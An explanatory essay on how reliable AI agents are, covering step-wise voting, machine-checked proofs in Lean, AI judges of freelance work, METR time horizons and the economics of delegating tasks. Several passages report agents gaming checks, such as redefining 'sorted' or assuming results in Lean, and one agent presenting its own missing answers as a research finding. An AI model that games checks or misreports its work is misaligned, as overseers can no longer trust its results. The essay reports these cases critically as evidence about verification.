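In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks in 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small non-reasoning model, without tools. Their scaffold called the model afresh for each move. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The model therefore never had to process a long history, and its error rate per move stayed about the same however many disks there were.

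An error rate of one in 1,000 would still produce about 1,000 errors over the whole task, so the scaffold sampled each move several times and accepted an answer once it had *k* more votes than any other.

To see how well this works, suppose that the right answer comes up with probability *p* and a single wrong answer with probability 1 − *p*. Take any series of votes in which the right answer wins. Reversing every vote gives a series in which the wrong answer wins. The first series has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as probable as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, which means that the right answer wins with probability

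*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

The table applies the formula to a model that gets 99.9% of moves right, which is roughly how accurate GPT-4.1-mini's shorter answers were.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1.05 | 35% |
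| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes and solved the puzzle without error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step. The method is very inefficient for this puzzle, making over three million calls to a language model to do what a short program does almost instantly, but it is of interest for tasks that nobody can write a program for.

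In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, taking a majority vote among a Gemma3 model's answers let it complete only slightly longer tasks. One probable reason is that the answers were all based on the same history, including its mistakes, whereas Meyerson and colleagues started each call with a fresh context.

### What voting requires

Voting helps only if the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, sampling until one answer leads by three votes reduces its chance of being right to 23%.

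Voting also requires answers that can be compared. A simple program can count identical answers, such as two calls that both move disk 1 from the first peg to the third, but two acceptable drafts of a contract clause will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether answers are equivalent, but that model can also make mistakes.

The steps must also be small. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model that had to produce 10,000 moves in one answer would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so correct answers would hardly ever accumulate votes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the division into steps is obvious, and each step only needs to pass on the position of the disks. The researchers also supplied the strategy. But an agent investigating why a company's sales have fallen has to work out the steps itself, and may discover at step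 50 that step 3 was a bad idea. In early trials, Meyerson and colleagues had models divide up multiplications of large numbers and vote on the divisions. The results were promising, but multiplication is still a task with one right answer.

Even in this uniform puzzle, errors weren't fully independent. Some moves received two wrong votes in a row more often than expected by chance, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused.

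### Small steps without votes

Dividing a task into steps can help even without voting. In the arithmetic experiment by Qiao and colleagues, agents that worked in steps did much better on long expressions than models that gave a single reply. The scaffold did no arithmetic and never told the model whether it was right.

The mix of errors changed too. GLM-4.5-Air made nearly two-thirds fewer mathematical errors as an agent, but answers that were cut off or badly formatted rose from 11 to 90. A scaffold can detect most formatting failures without knowing the right answer, and could ask the model again. Of the remaining mathematical errors, 66 were miscalculations, which a calculator would prevent, and the other 60 were wrong decisions about which operation to do next. Wrong decisions are the hardest errors to remove in most real work, because a calculator can't make the decision.

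### Mistakes that survive tools and votes

Some of the failures came from flaws in the tests, which included impossible river crossings and tower puzzles too large for the token budget. The models also made real mistakes in long sequences of moves, but an agent can avoid these by running a program or, where the task allows it, by voting on single steps.

Neither remedy works when the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, which METR's repeated runs suggest is common in longer tasks. A vote among those attempts will select the wrong answer.

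A chain of thought that Shojaee and colleagues published shows how this could happen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was working on River Crossing with two pairs, and sent both actors across while their agents stayed behind. The rules allow this, but the model concluded that it had broken them. With a tool, it could have written a program to search every arrangement of people and boat, of which there are only 128 even for three pairs. But a model that has misread the rules will write the misreading into its program, which will then run without errors and return the same wrong result each time. Only a check against the original rules will reveal the mistake.

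## Can AI agents' work be checked reliably?

If its work is easy to check reliably, even an agent that usually fails can be useful. An agent that gets a task right one time in five, with random failures, needs five attempts on average to succeed. Its employer can discard the failed attempts, but only if a check shows which ones they are.

Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's answers are right, and that a check accepts all of these but also a share *b* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

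*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·*b*).

| Agent's answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right, if the check misses 5% of errors | The same, if it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |

A check that catches 19 out of 20 errors is good enough for tasks the agent often gets right. On tasks the agent hardly ever gets right, most of the answers the check accepts are wrong. Repeating the task until the check accepts an answer doesn't make that answer more likely to be right, because the chance that an accepted answer is right is the same on every attempt.

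### The corollary about checking

Sikka and Sikka argue that agents can't check one another's work. In their corollary, one agent does a task that takes at least *n*³ steps, and a second agent has to verify the result. They say verification would in general also take at least *n*³ steps, which is more than the second agent can perform. They also say verification is often harder than the task itself.

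The corollary has the same flaw as the theorem, because the limit it uses applies to a single token and not to a whole answer. It also assumes that checking an answer takes as long as finding it, and the paper's own example of matrix multiplication shows that this is false. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check whether a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. His method multiplies *B* by a random list *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 rounds, with a new list each time, leave less than one chance in a million of missing the error. Each round takes about 3*n*² multiplications. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to calculate the product by the textbook method.

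### Short routes and shortest routes

How hard it is to check a delivery route through 20 cities depends on what the agent claims about it. If the agent claims the route is shorter than 1,000 km, anyone can check by adding up the 20 distances and confirming that no city is missing. A claim that no shorter route exists is much harder to check, because it covers every other route too.

Sikka and Sikka use the harder claim, and get their figure of 10¹⁷ comparisons by assuming that the checker may not use "precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations". But bounds are the normal way to check such a claim. If each city on a map is the centre of a circle and no two circles overlap, any round trip has to go from the edge of each circle to its centre and back out, so it is at least twice as long as the sum of the radii. If the radii add up to 480 km, every route is at least 960 km long,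 and a route of 980 km is at most about 2% longer than the shortest.

Finding good circles takes skill, but checking them takes only 190 comparisons between pairs of cities and one sum. More elaborate bounds can often close the remaining gap. The team that found the shortest tour through 85,900 points published code and data that let others confirm the result without repeating the search. Most complexity theorists doubt that every shortest route has a short proof of this kind, so some routes probably remain hard to check. Still, an employer can ask an agent for evidence along with the answer, a possibility the corollary omits.

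Software is similar. Running a program on a test takes seconds, and if 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all give the right output, one can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs of that kind. That may be enough for a tool that sorts holiday photos, but not for a program that attackers will probe for the one input that breaks it. Sikka and Sikka rightly say that large designs have too many states to check exhaustively. A system with 100 on/off switches has about 10³⁰ states. But a mathematical proof can cover all of them at once, and a machine can check the proof.

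### Proofs that a machine can check

In the Wired article about the Sikkas' paper, Tudor Achim, a founder of the company Harmonic, described a way to catch the errors of unreliable models. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, writes its arguments in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. It rejects any proof with a false step, so the language model's hallucinations don't end up in accepted proofs.

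A result from March 2026 shows how well checking AI agents' work can go. Paul Erdős asked how many numbers in a set of *m* whole numbers can always be paired with different multiples of themselves inside an interval twice as long as the largest number. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (van Doorn, Li and Tang, 2026) gives the exact answer, which is 20 for a set of 100 numbers. ChatGPT drafted the proof, and the AI system Aristotle turned it into 1,116 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

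The three mathematicians noticed that ChatGPT's draft was wrong only after Lean had accepted the proof. The draft needed a rule that gave each number its own pair of multiples, but in one case its rule could give two numbers the same pair. This was confusing until they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked.

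Proofs that have not been checked by computer are more likely to contain undetected errors. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, about 45% of them with code in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

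Lean has had a bug that made it possible to prove false statements, but a more common problem is that models find shortcuts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. This trick is easy to detect because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof. A shortcut in a definition is harder to spot. For instance, an agent asked to prove that a program sorts every list could define "sorted" so that any list qualifies. One group of agents used this type of shortcut to pass 34 of 71 tasks.

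### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the one they wanted. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem from first-year mathematics, that every continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point. The correct statement is that there is a point *x* whose value is at least as high as the value at every point *y*. Swapping the order of "there is" and "every" gives a different statement, that for every *y* there is some *x* whose value is at least as high. This is trivially true, because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean accepts both statements as well-formed, so a model could prove the second without proving the theorem.

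Such mistakes are common even in the collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems, many of them versions of the same problem. They found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as statements with counterexamples or conditions that nothing can satisfy. Some errors come from Lean's conventions, such as 2 − 3 equalling 0 in the natural numbers.

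AI reviewers sometimes miss false statements. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a large Lean project in statistics, reports three that survived several rounds of review by the AI. The agent kept trying to restructure the proofs until a human constructed counterexamples.

A statement can also be ambiguous before anyone translates it. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof for another Erdős problem, number 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts that the published problem was vague and that members of an online forum decided the proof settled only part of it. Once the members had agreed on what Erdős probably meant, the two systems proved that version too, two days after the first announcement.

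The Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies, or differ from the paper's proof. OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026 by constructing a space that has the shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to refute the conjecture, while the papers claim infinitely many. A Cambridge team found different proofs in the Lean code and the paper for OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

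Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking the proof. Lean checks the proof, so a person only has to read the statement and definitions, but that person must know what the result was for.

### A verifier that reads ordinary prose

Most mathematics and almost all office work is done outside Lean. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose. One part proposes a solution, a verifier looks for errors and a third part revises, until the verifier approves an answer or the attempts run out. All three use a Gemini model. The Aletheia team's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can find flaws it had missed once it is shown its answer separately from its chain of thought. This may be because a long chain of thought makes a wrong answer look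 well supported.

Aletheia answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems with 96% accuracy. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of exercises for doctoral students, and more than 82% of those answers were right.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 test of an AI system on 700 Erdős problems that a website listed as open. The system's verifier accepted answers to 212 of them. Human mathematicians graded 200 of these answers as right or wrong and found that 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a misreading of the question, often a trivial one. Only 13 solved the problem that Erdős had meant.

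The drop in technically correct answers from 96% to 31.5% is roughly what the formula for imperfect checks predicts when right answers become scarce, although the verifier probably also misses more errors in harder mathematics. The verifier still saved the mathematicians a lot of work by withholding answers to 488 problems. Later models are much stronger, but there will still be problems they rarely solve, and on those a verifier of this quality would again pass mostly wrong answers.

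*LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating papers into Lean, says that a complete Lean proof closes the gap that Aletheia's results revealed. That is true of the 137 flawed answers, none of which could have passed Lean as written. But Lean can accept a correct proof of a misread question. LeanMarathon avoids this problem because its users supply the exact statements to prove.

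Human checkers aren't perfectly reliable either. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, and one rejected it because it didn't specify which "standard comparison theorems" one step relied on. The graders still disagreed after discussing it. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in manuscripts.

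### Judging freelance work

A client who commissions an advertisement or a floor plan can't formally specify what would be acceptable. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, tests agents on real freelance projects of this kind. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as no worse than a professional's. Because human evaluation is expensive, the researchers built an automated judge, an agent that opens both versions in the appropriate software and compares them. They set its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the projects by four older models, close to the 3.3% that the human evaluators accepted.

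Then they applied the judge to two newer models, with the results that Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports:

| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Humans had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge passed, even assuming it passed every project they accepted. That is close to the share of flawed answers that Aletheia's verifier let through. The judge's agreement with humans on older models was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the researchers had tuned the judge to match the total number of projects humans accepted, and it could do that without accepting the same projects.

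The judge's ranking of the models did closely match the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). So it can help a researcher compare two agents, but a client deciding whether to pay for a particular floor plan needs a different check.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The picture looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to discover this, and using professional software is one of the things agents do worst. This may also be why the judge was too generous to newer AI models in particular. Their work probably looks better at first sight, but only a competent user of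 the software would find the remaining faults.

### Why a flawed critic can still help

The same researchers nevertheless found an AI checker useful while the work was under way. Agents tend to overrate their own output, so a separate critic agent opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the client's brief. The first agent then revised the work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results but doesn't say by how much.

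This is compatible with the judge's failure because a critic has an easier job. The critic only has to find some real faults, and a fault is usually easy to confirm once pointed out, such as a voice-over that ends before the animation or a room with no door. A judge has to establish that no serious fault remains, which is like showing that no shorter route exists. Even when the critic finds no more faults, the work may still contain any that it can't detect.

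Adding more critics of the same kind may not help much. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose members made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

### Which work has cheap checks

How reliably work can be checked depends more on whether someone can state the requirements exactly and test them without repeating the work than on how hard the work was to do. Lean can check a proof that took thousands of agents to find, but no program can reliably predict whether a client will like a one-minute advertisement.

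| Work | What a cheap check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The statement follows from its assumptions | Whether it is the statement that somebody wanted |
| Delivery route | Its length and, with a good bound, how close it is to the best | Whether the list of stops was right |
| Program with tests | It works on the tested inputs and nearly always on similar ones | Rare inputs and hostile ones |
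| Bookkeeping | The totals match the bank statement | Whether each payment is in the right category |
| Design, video or written report | The files open and all the requested parts are there | Whether a client would accept the result |

Many jobs include both work that a program can check and work that needs human judgment. An agent that prepares a company's annual report, for example, produces tables that a program can reconcile with the accounts, and an explanation of why profits fell, which only somebody who knows the business can judge. The employer could rely on automatic checks for the tables and have people review only the explanation.

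## How quickly are agents improving at real work?

Agents are easiest to test on work that a program can check, because the program can grade thousands of attempts. The longest record of agents' progress, METR's time horizons, therefore comes mostly from software tasks. Newer tests use freelance projects and office work that people have to judge. Agents are improving at these too, but from a much lower level.

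### How METR measures a time horizon

METR takes its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It uses the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

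A long task also has to be hard to split up. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

An agent attempts every task six times, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. On this curve, the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) on a task of length *t* are

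odds = (*T*₅₀/*t*)^β,

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one, β is about 0.6. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

### How fast the horizons double

In January 2026, METR revisited its finding that the 50% horizon doubles about every seven months, using 228 tasks instead of 170 and new estimates for 14 models. The rate of growth depends heavily on where one starts counting:

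| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Some of the recent speed of improvement comes from METR's change of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days with the new tasks and 165 days with the old ones. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR prefers the new set, though it thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Because the doubling time changed by 34 days when the number of tasks grew by a third, it is not known to within a few weeks.

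Progress shows no sign of slowing in models released after the revision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, a doubling about every 100 days. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling time would be less than five months.

### Too few long tasks

METR could say only that the 50% horizon for the preview of Claude Mythos in May 2026 was at least 16 hours, with a wide margin of error. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

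By August 2026 METR had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, partly because testing a model takes a week or two and METR has limited staff. But METR had already said in January that its set included relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. If the published horizons stopped rising now, it would be hard to tell whether the agents had reached their limit or the tasks had become too easy to measure further improvement.

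METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, so a professional who already knows the code would often need less time. Most jobs also involve other people and standards of success that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

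Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in several other areas, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's is between six and seven doublings behind. It would reach today's software horizon in about two and a half years at 131 days per doubling, or about three and a half years at 196 days. This assumes that the same growth continues in that field, which is least certain for work that is hard to score.

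### From six freelance projects to 38

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test consists of 240 real projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours per project. They were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects for which evaluators accept the agent's work. The published figures come from human evaluators because the automated judge proved too generous.

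The best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, as the Center for AI Safety reports. The rates correspond to these numbers of projects:

| Agent | Set-up | Projects out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | Original | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | New, $50 per project | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | New, $50 per project | 20 | 8.3% |
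| Claude Fable 5 | New, $150 per project | 38 | 15.8% |

With 240 projects, chance could move the top score by four or five percentage points either way, but it can't explain a rise from six successful projects to 38. Fable 5's first published score, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. If it had failed all the missing projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

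The test set-up changed along with the models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with over 30 professional programs, which they could operate by clicking and typing. It also added the critic that sends faulty work back for revision. Fable 5 had three times the budget of the other two models because its tokens cost more. The published comparison includes no older model in the new set-up, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 4.2% is due to better models. This makes no difference to clients, who receive whatever the whole system produces, but it should matter to forecasters because giving agents proper design software is an improvement that can happen only once.

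The agents' success rate on these projects stays flat or rises slightly as the time a person would need increases, whereas in METR's tests it falls. Agents finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

METR's tasks resemble one another, so longer ones are usually harder. Freelance projects differ in kind, and an agent's success depends more on whether it can use the right program or hear musical notes than on how long the job takes. So even if agents reach a time horizon of a month, that wouldn't show that they could do most month-long jobs.

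### Chart-making at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on the work of its own staff. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from real work there, and they failed all three. Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric, a list of requirements that Epoch would also apply to an employee's work. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over to an agent that met 100% of them. If an employee had submitted any of the leaders' work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

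The missing 35% may be the harder part. Agents were good at suggesting research directions, for example, but worse at turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted that finding would have been worse off than with no report, even though the report might meet many of the other requirements.

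In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for employees.

Epoch nevertheless now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch has also removed the task from the test. Removing it is sensible for a test meant to stay difficult, but it hides some progress, because a task leaves the average just when an agent masters it. The scores also come from a single employer and cover only a few months, so they are better evidence of how far agents are from fully automating Epoch's work than of how quickly they are getting there.

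### Why high scores produce so little finished work

Agents can score well on tests that give partial credit even when hardly any of their work is ready to use. AA-Briefcase, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, gives agents projects that would take weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met more requirements than any other model but met every requirement on just 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

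Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. Suppose that a task has 10 or 20 requirements and that an agent meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Requirements met on average | Tasks with all 10 met | Tasks with all 20 met |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Real failures cluster, so an agent with the same average score will finish more tasks than this. Even so, a large improvement on a test with partial credit, such as from 65% to 90%, still leaves most tasks unfinished. The agent finishes most of them only when it gains the last few points. Automation may therefore lag behind test scores for a long time and then catch up quickly.

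Agents have completed only about a quarter of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments from the University of California, Berkeley. The test also has a partial-credit score. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November, which put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above its predecessor in partial credit, at less than a third of the cost. Astra also scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 in those figures, but its score includes all 122 tasks, while Fable's leaves out nine that involved a fallback model.

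The same article describes a stricter test, in which a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt could be from 62.5%, if the model always fails the remaining questions, to 91%, if every question is equally hard for it.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations, the way Agents' Last Exam does. They would rather test areas where the best models will matter most, such as chip design and biology, and leave out government and real estate. That makes sense for comparing expensive models, but a test of whether agents can automate all work has to include government and real estate.

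The gap has other causes besides partial credit. Hong and colleagues point out that most tests include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is an impression supported by mostly negative user feedback, not a measurement, but it fits the failures at Epoch, where agents did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgment. Most people who use AI at work still use it for only part of a task, according to polling cited in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*.

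### Research inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies can watch agents do real work every day, and they use agents most in their own research. OpenAI estimated in *The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of one set of research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Staff had given the agents these tasks, each of which would take a person two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that delivers models to users.

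METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model from February, implies about 70% success on three-hour tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents used much newer models but succeeded only 46% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different companies' models and are based on different measures of success. Still, it suggests that a time horizon measured on tidy, self-contained tasks overstates what agents can do unaided on messier tasks at work.

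The 46% figure is also an imperfect measure of progress, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. It understates progress if they give agents harder tasks as the models improve, and overstates progress if they have learned which tasks agents are good at.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports from OpenAI's September figures that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention. The same figures showed agents working 3.1 days for every day worked by a human researcher, but eWeek notes that this doesn't mean 3.1 times as much research. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power, and nobody has separated the two effects. In a small sign that the agents do useful work, Fortune reports that several teams at OpenAI stopped holding office hours for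 researchers with technical problems because agents now deal with most of those problems.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with up to 3 times possible. If the same factor applied to time horizons, those of Anthropic's models would now double in about seven weeks instead of three months.

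Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It is still better evidence than the staff survey that Anthropic used in a February risk report. METR (2026) criticised that survey for its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them, and cited earlier research in which people had trouble judging how much AI helped them.

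### What a ceiling would look like

A ceiling on agents' reliability should show first in the measures that demand the most reliability. If no agent could exceed a 70% success rate on tasks longer than an hour, for example, the 50% horizon could keep growing, but the 80% horizon would stay below an hour. The 80% horizon instead rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than three hours for the Mythos preview in little over a year. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

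Progress on the Remote Labor Index seemed to stall for a while. "After six months we are still seeing less than 5%," Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who contributed to the index, said in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. The rate passed 15% soon afterwards. Half a year with little change was weak evidence of a limit, particularly when that change amounted to a few projects out of 240.

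None of these measures shows a ceiling so far, but most possible ceilings wouldn't be visible yet. Growth far below a ceiling looks much the same wherever the ceiling is, so an automation rate of 15.8% is compatible with a limit of 30% or with no limit. METR gives this as a reason not to fit a levelling-off curve to its time horizons, because tiny differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the limit.

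A ceiling could also apply to only some kinds of work. METR's time horizons could keep doubling while agents still misread what clients want, because METR's tasks state exactly what is wanted. Short jobs that agents still fail, such as transcribing music, may therefore be a better place to look for a limit than software tasks that take a month.

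## What can be automated if agents stay unreliable?

Even if agents never complete more than 70% of complex tasks correctly, employers could still use them for a good deal of work. An agent is worth trying on a task if trying it first costs less on average than going straight to a person.

### When it pays to try an agent first

Let *h* be the cost of having a person do the task, *a* the cost of running the agent, *v* the cost of checking its result and *p* the probability that it succeeds. An employer who tries the agent first always pays *a* + *v*, and also pays *h* if the agent fails. This is cheaper than going straight to the person if

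*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)·*h* < *h*, or more simply, *p* > (*a* + *v*)/*h*.

If the person costs $200, the agent $50 and the check $30, the agent saves money when it succeeds more than 80/200, or 40%, of the time. So an agent can save money even if it fails more often than it succeeds. One that succeeds 70% of the time lowers the average cost from $200 to $140. But if the check also cost $200, even a perfect agent would cost more to use than the person.

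Real checks miss some failures. Suppose that the check misses a share *m* of them, and that each missed failure costs the employer *L*. The person then redoes only the failures that the check catches, and trying the agent pays if

*h* − *a* − *v* > (1 − *p*)·[(1 − *m*)·*h* + *m*·*L*].

The left side is what the employer saves when the agent succeeds, here $120. The expression in square brackets is the average cost of a failure. If the check misses one failure in ten and a missed failure costs $5,000, the average is $680, so the agent can fail at most 120/680 of the time, or about 18%. The minimum reliability rises from 40% to about 82%, and the agent with 70% reliability is no longer worth using.

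The table keeps the other costs the same and varies only the cost of a missed failure.

| Cost of a missed failure | Possible example | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | A clumsy paragraph in a first draft | 34% |
| $5,000 | A mistake in a client's tax return | 82% |
| $100,000 | A missing clause in a contract | 98.8% |
| $1 billion | A serious accident at a power plant | 99.9999% |

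The same agent can thus be a bargain for drafts, which somebody will revise anyway, and useless for running a power plant.

If agents' reliability stopped improving, better checks could still make more work worth delegating. In the $5,000 case, even an agent that cost nothing would need to succeed 75% of the time. If the check missed only one failure in 100, an agent that cost $50, as before, would need to succeed only 52% of the time.

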